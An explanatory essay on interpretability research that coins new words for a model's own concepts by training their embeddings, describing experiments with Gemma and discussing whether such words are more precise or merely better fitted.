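A natural language autoencoder has to use words that already exist. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that those words often don't match a model's concepts. Researchers once called a unit that tracked the emotional tone of text a "sentiment neuron", for instance, but the model's concept of sentiment probably differs from ours. Calling that concept "sentiment$_M$", with $M$ for machine, would remind readers that they still have to find out what the word means.

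Hewitt and colleagues agree that English may already be able to describe any concept, if the description is long enough, but they think this would be cumbersome. People would find it hard to discuss houses if they had to spell out what a house is every time, and they couldn't easily form words like "houseboat". Hewitt and colleagues also doubt that the gap between human and model concepts will close as models improve, because models with superhuman abilities will probably have more concepts that people lack.

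To create a new word $w$, they add it to a model's vocabulary and train only its embedding $E_w$, the list of numbers that represents it. The training data contains prompts $x$ that include the word, each with a preferred response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$:

$$\min_{E_w}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(x, y_c, y_r)\right]$$

The loss $\ell$ falls as the model comes to favour the preferred response. Everything else in the model stays fixed, so its behaviour on prompts without the new word does not change.

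In their first experiment, they replaced "ensure" with a new word in requests for responses of a given length, such as 600 to 1,000 words. A Gemma model often met the requested length on the test prompts when given the new word, but never when given "ensure".

The second word was meant to make responses more varied. When Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma to guess a secret number from 1 to 9, it nearly always chose 5 or 7. Even after 100 guesses, it had only about a 20 percent chance of having found the number, while random guessing would reach 69 percent after ten. The new word made Gemma's guesses much more varied and much more likely to include the secret number.

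The researchers meant the third word, "good$_M$", to capture Gemma's own idea of a good response. Gemma rated several of its responses to each prompt, and the researchers trained the word on the highest- and lowest-rated ones. Gemma later gave "extremely good$_M$" responses an average of 3.8 out of 5 and "extremely not good$_M$" responses 3.2. When a request for a tiramisu recipe included "extremely not good$_M$", Gemma refused, even though the training had not used "not" with the new word.

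### More precise or just better fitted?

In the first experiment, the new word made Gemma more likely to comply with the request but didn't make the request more precise, since "between 600 and 1,000 words" was already clear. "Good$_M$" may fit Gemma's ratings better than "good" does, but a person who reads it still doesn't know exactly which responses it covers. The tiramisu refusal suggests that Gemma rates refusals poorly, which helps a reader understand "good$_M$" but doesn't define it.

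The new word's embedding is an exact list of numbers, but that doesn't give people an exact meaning for the word. Every ordinary word in the model's vocabulary also has an exact embedding, including vague words like "related".

A tester could ask a model to define its new word in English, then replace the word with the definition and see whether the model responds the same way. A close match would support the definition, although a definition such as "helpful and related to the question" could pass the test and still be vague to a person.

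The difference between fit and precision is clearer if we coin "pizzish" for whatever activates the pizza neuron. The word covers exactly the right text by definition, so its F1 is 1.00. But someone who has just learned the word can't predict anything from it, because it only renames the neuron's behaviour.

People could learn to use "pizzish" from examples. Hewitt and colleagues point to a study in which four top grandmasters learned concepts taken from the chess program AlphaZero, so people can learn at least some unfamiliar machine concepts. Learners of "pizzish" could also check their guesses by running text through the model. This check wouldn't work for "related to pizza", because the neuron doesn't determine what the English phrase means.

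An experiment could measure precision and fit separately. One group would learn "pizzish" and another would read "mentions of pizza and related food items", and both would see the same examples of text that does and doesn't activate the neuron. Both groups would then classify new foods. Agreement within each group would measure the precision of its label, and the F1 of its answers against the neuron's activations would measure fit. If the "pizzish" group had a higher F1 but its members disagreed about flour as often as those in the other group, the new word would fit the neuron better without being more precise.
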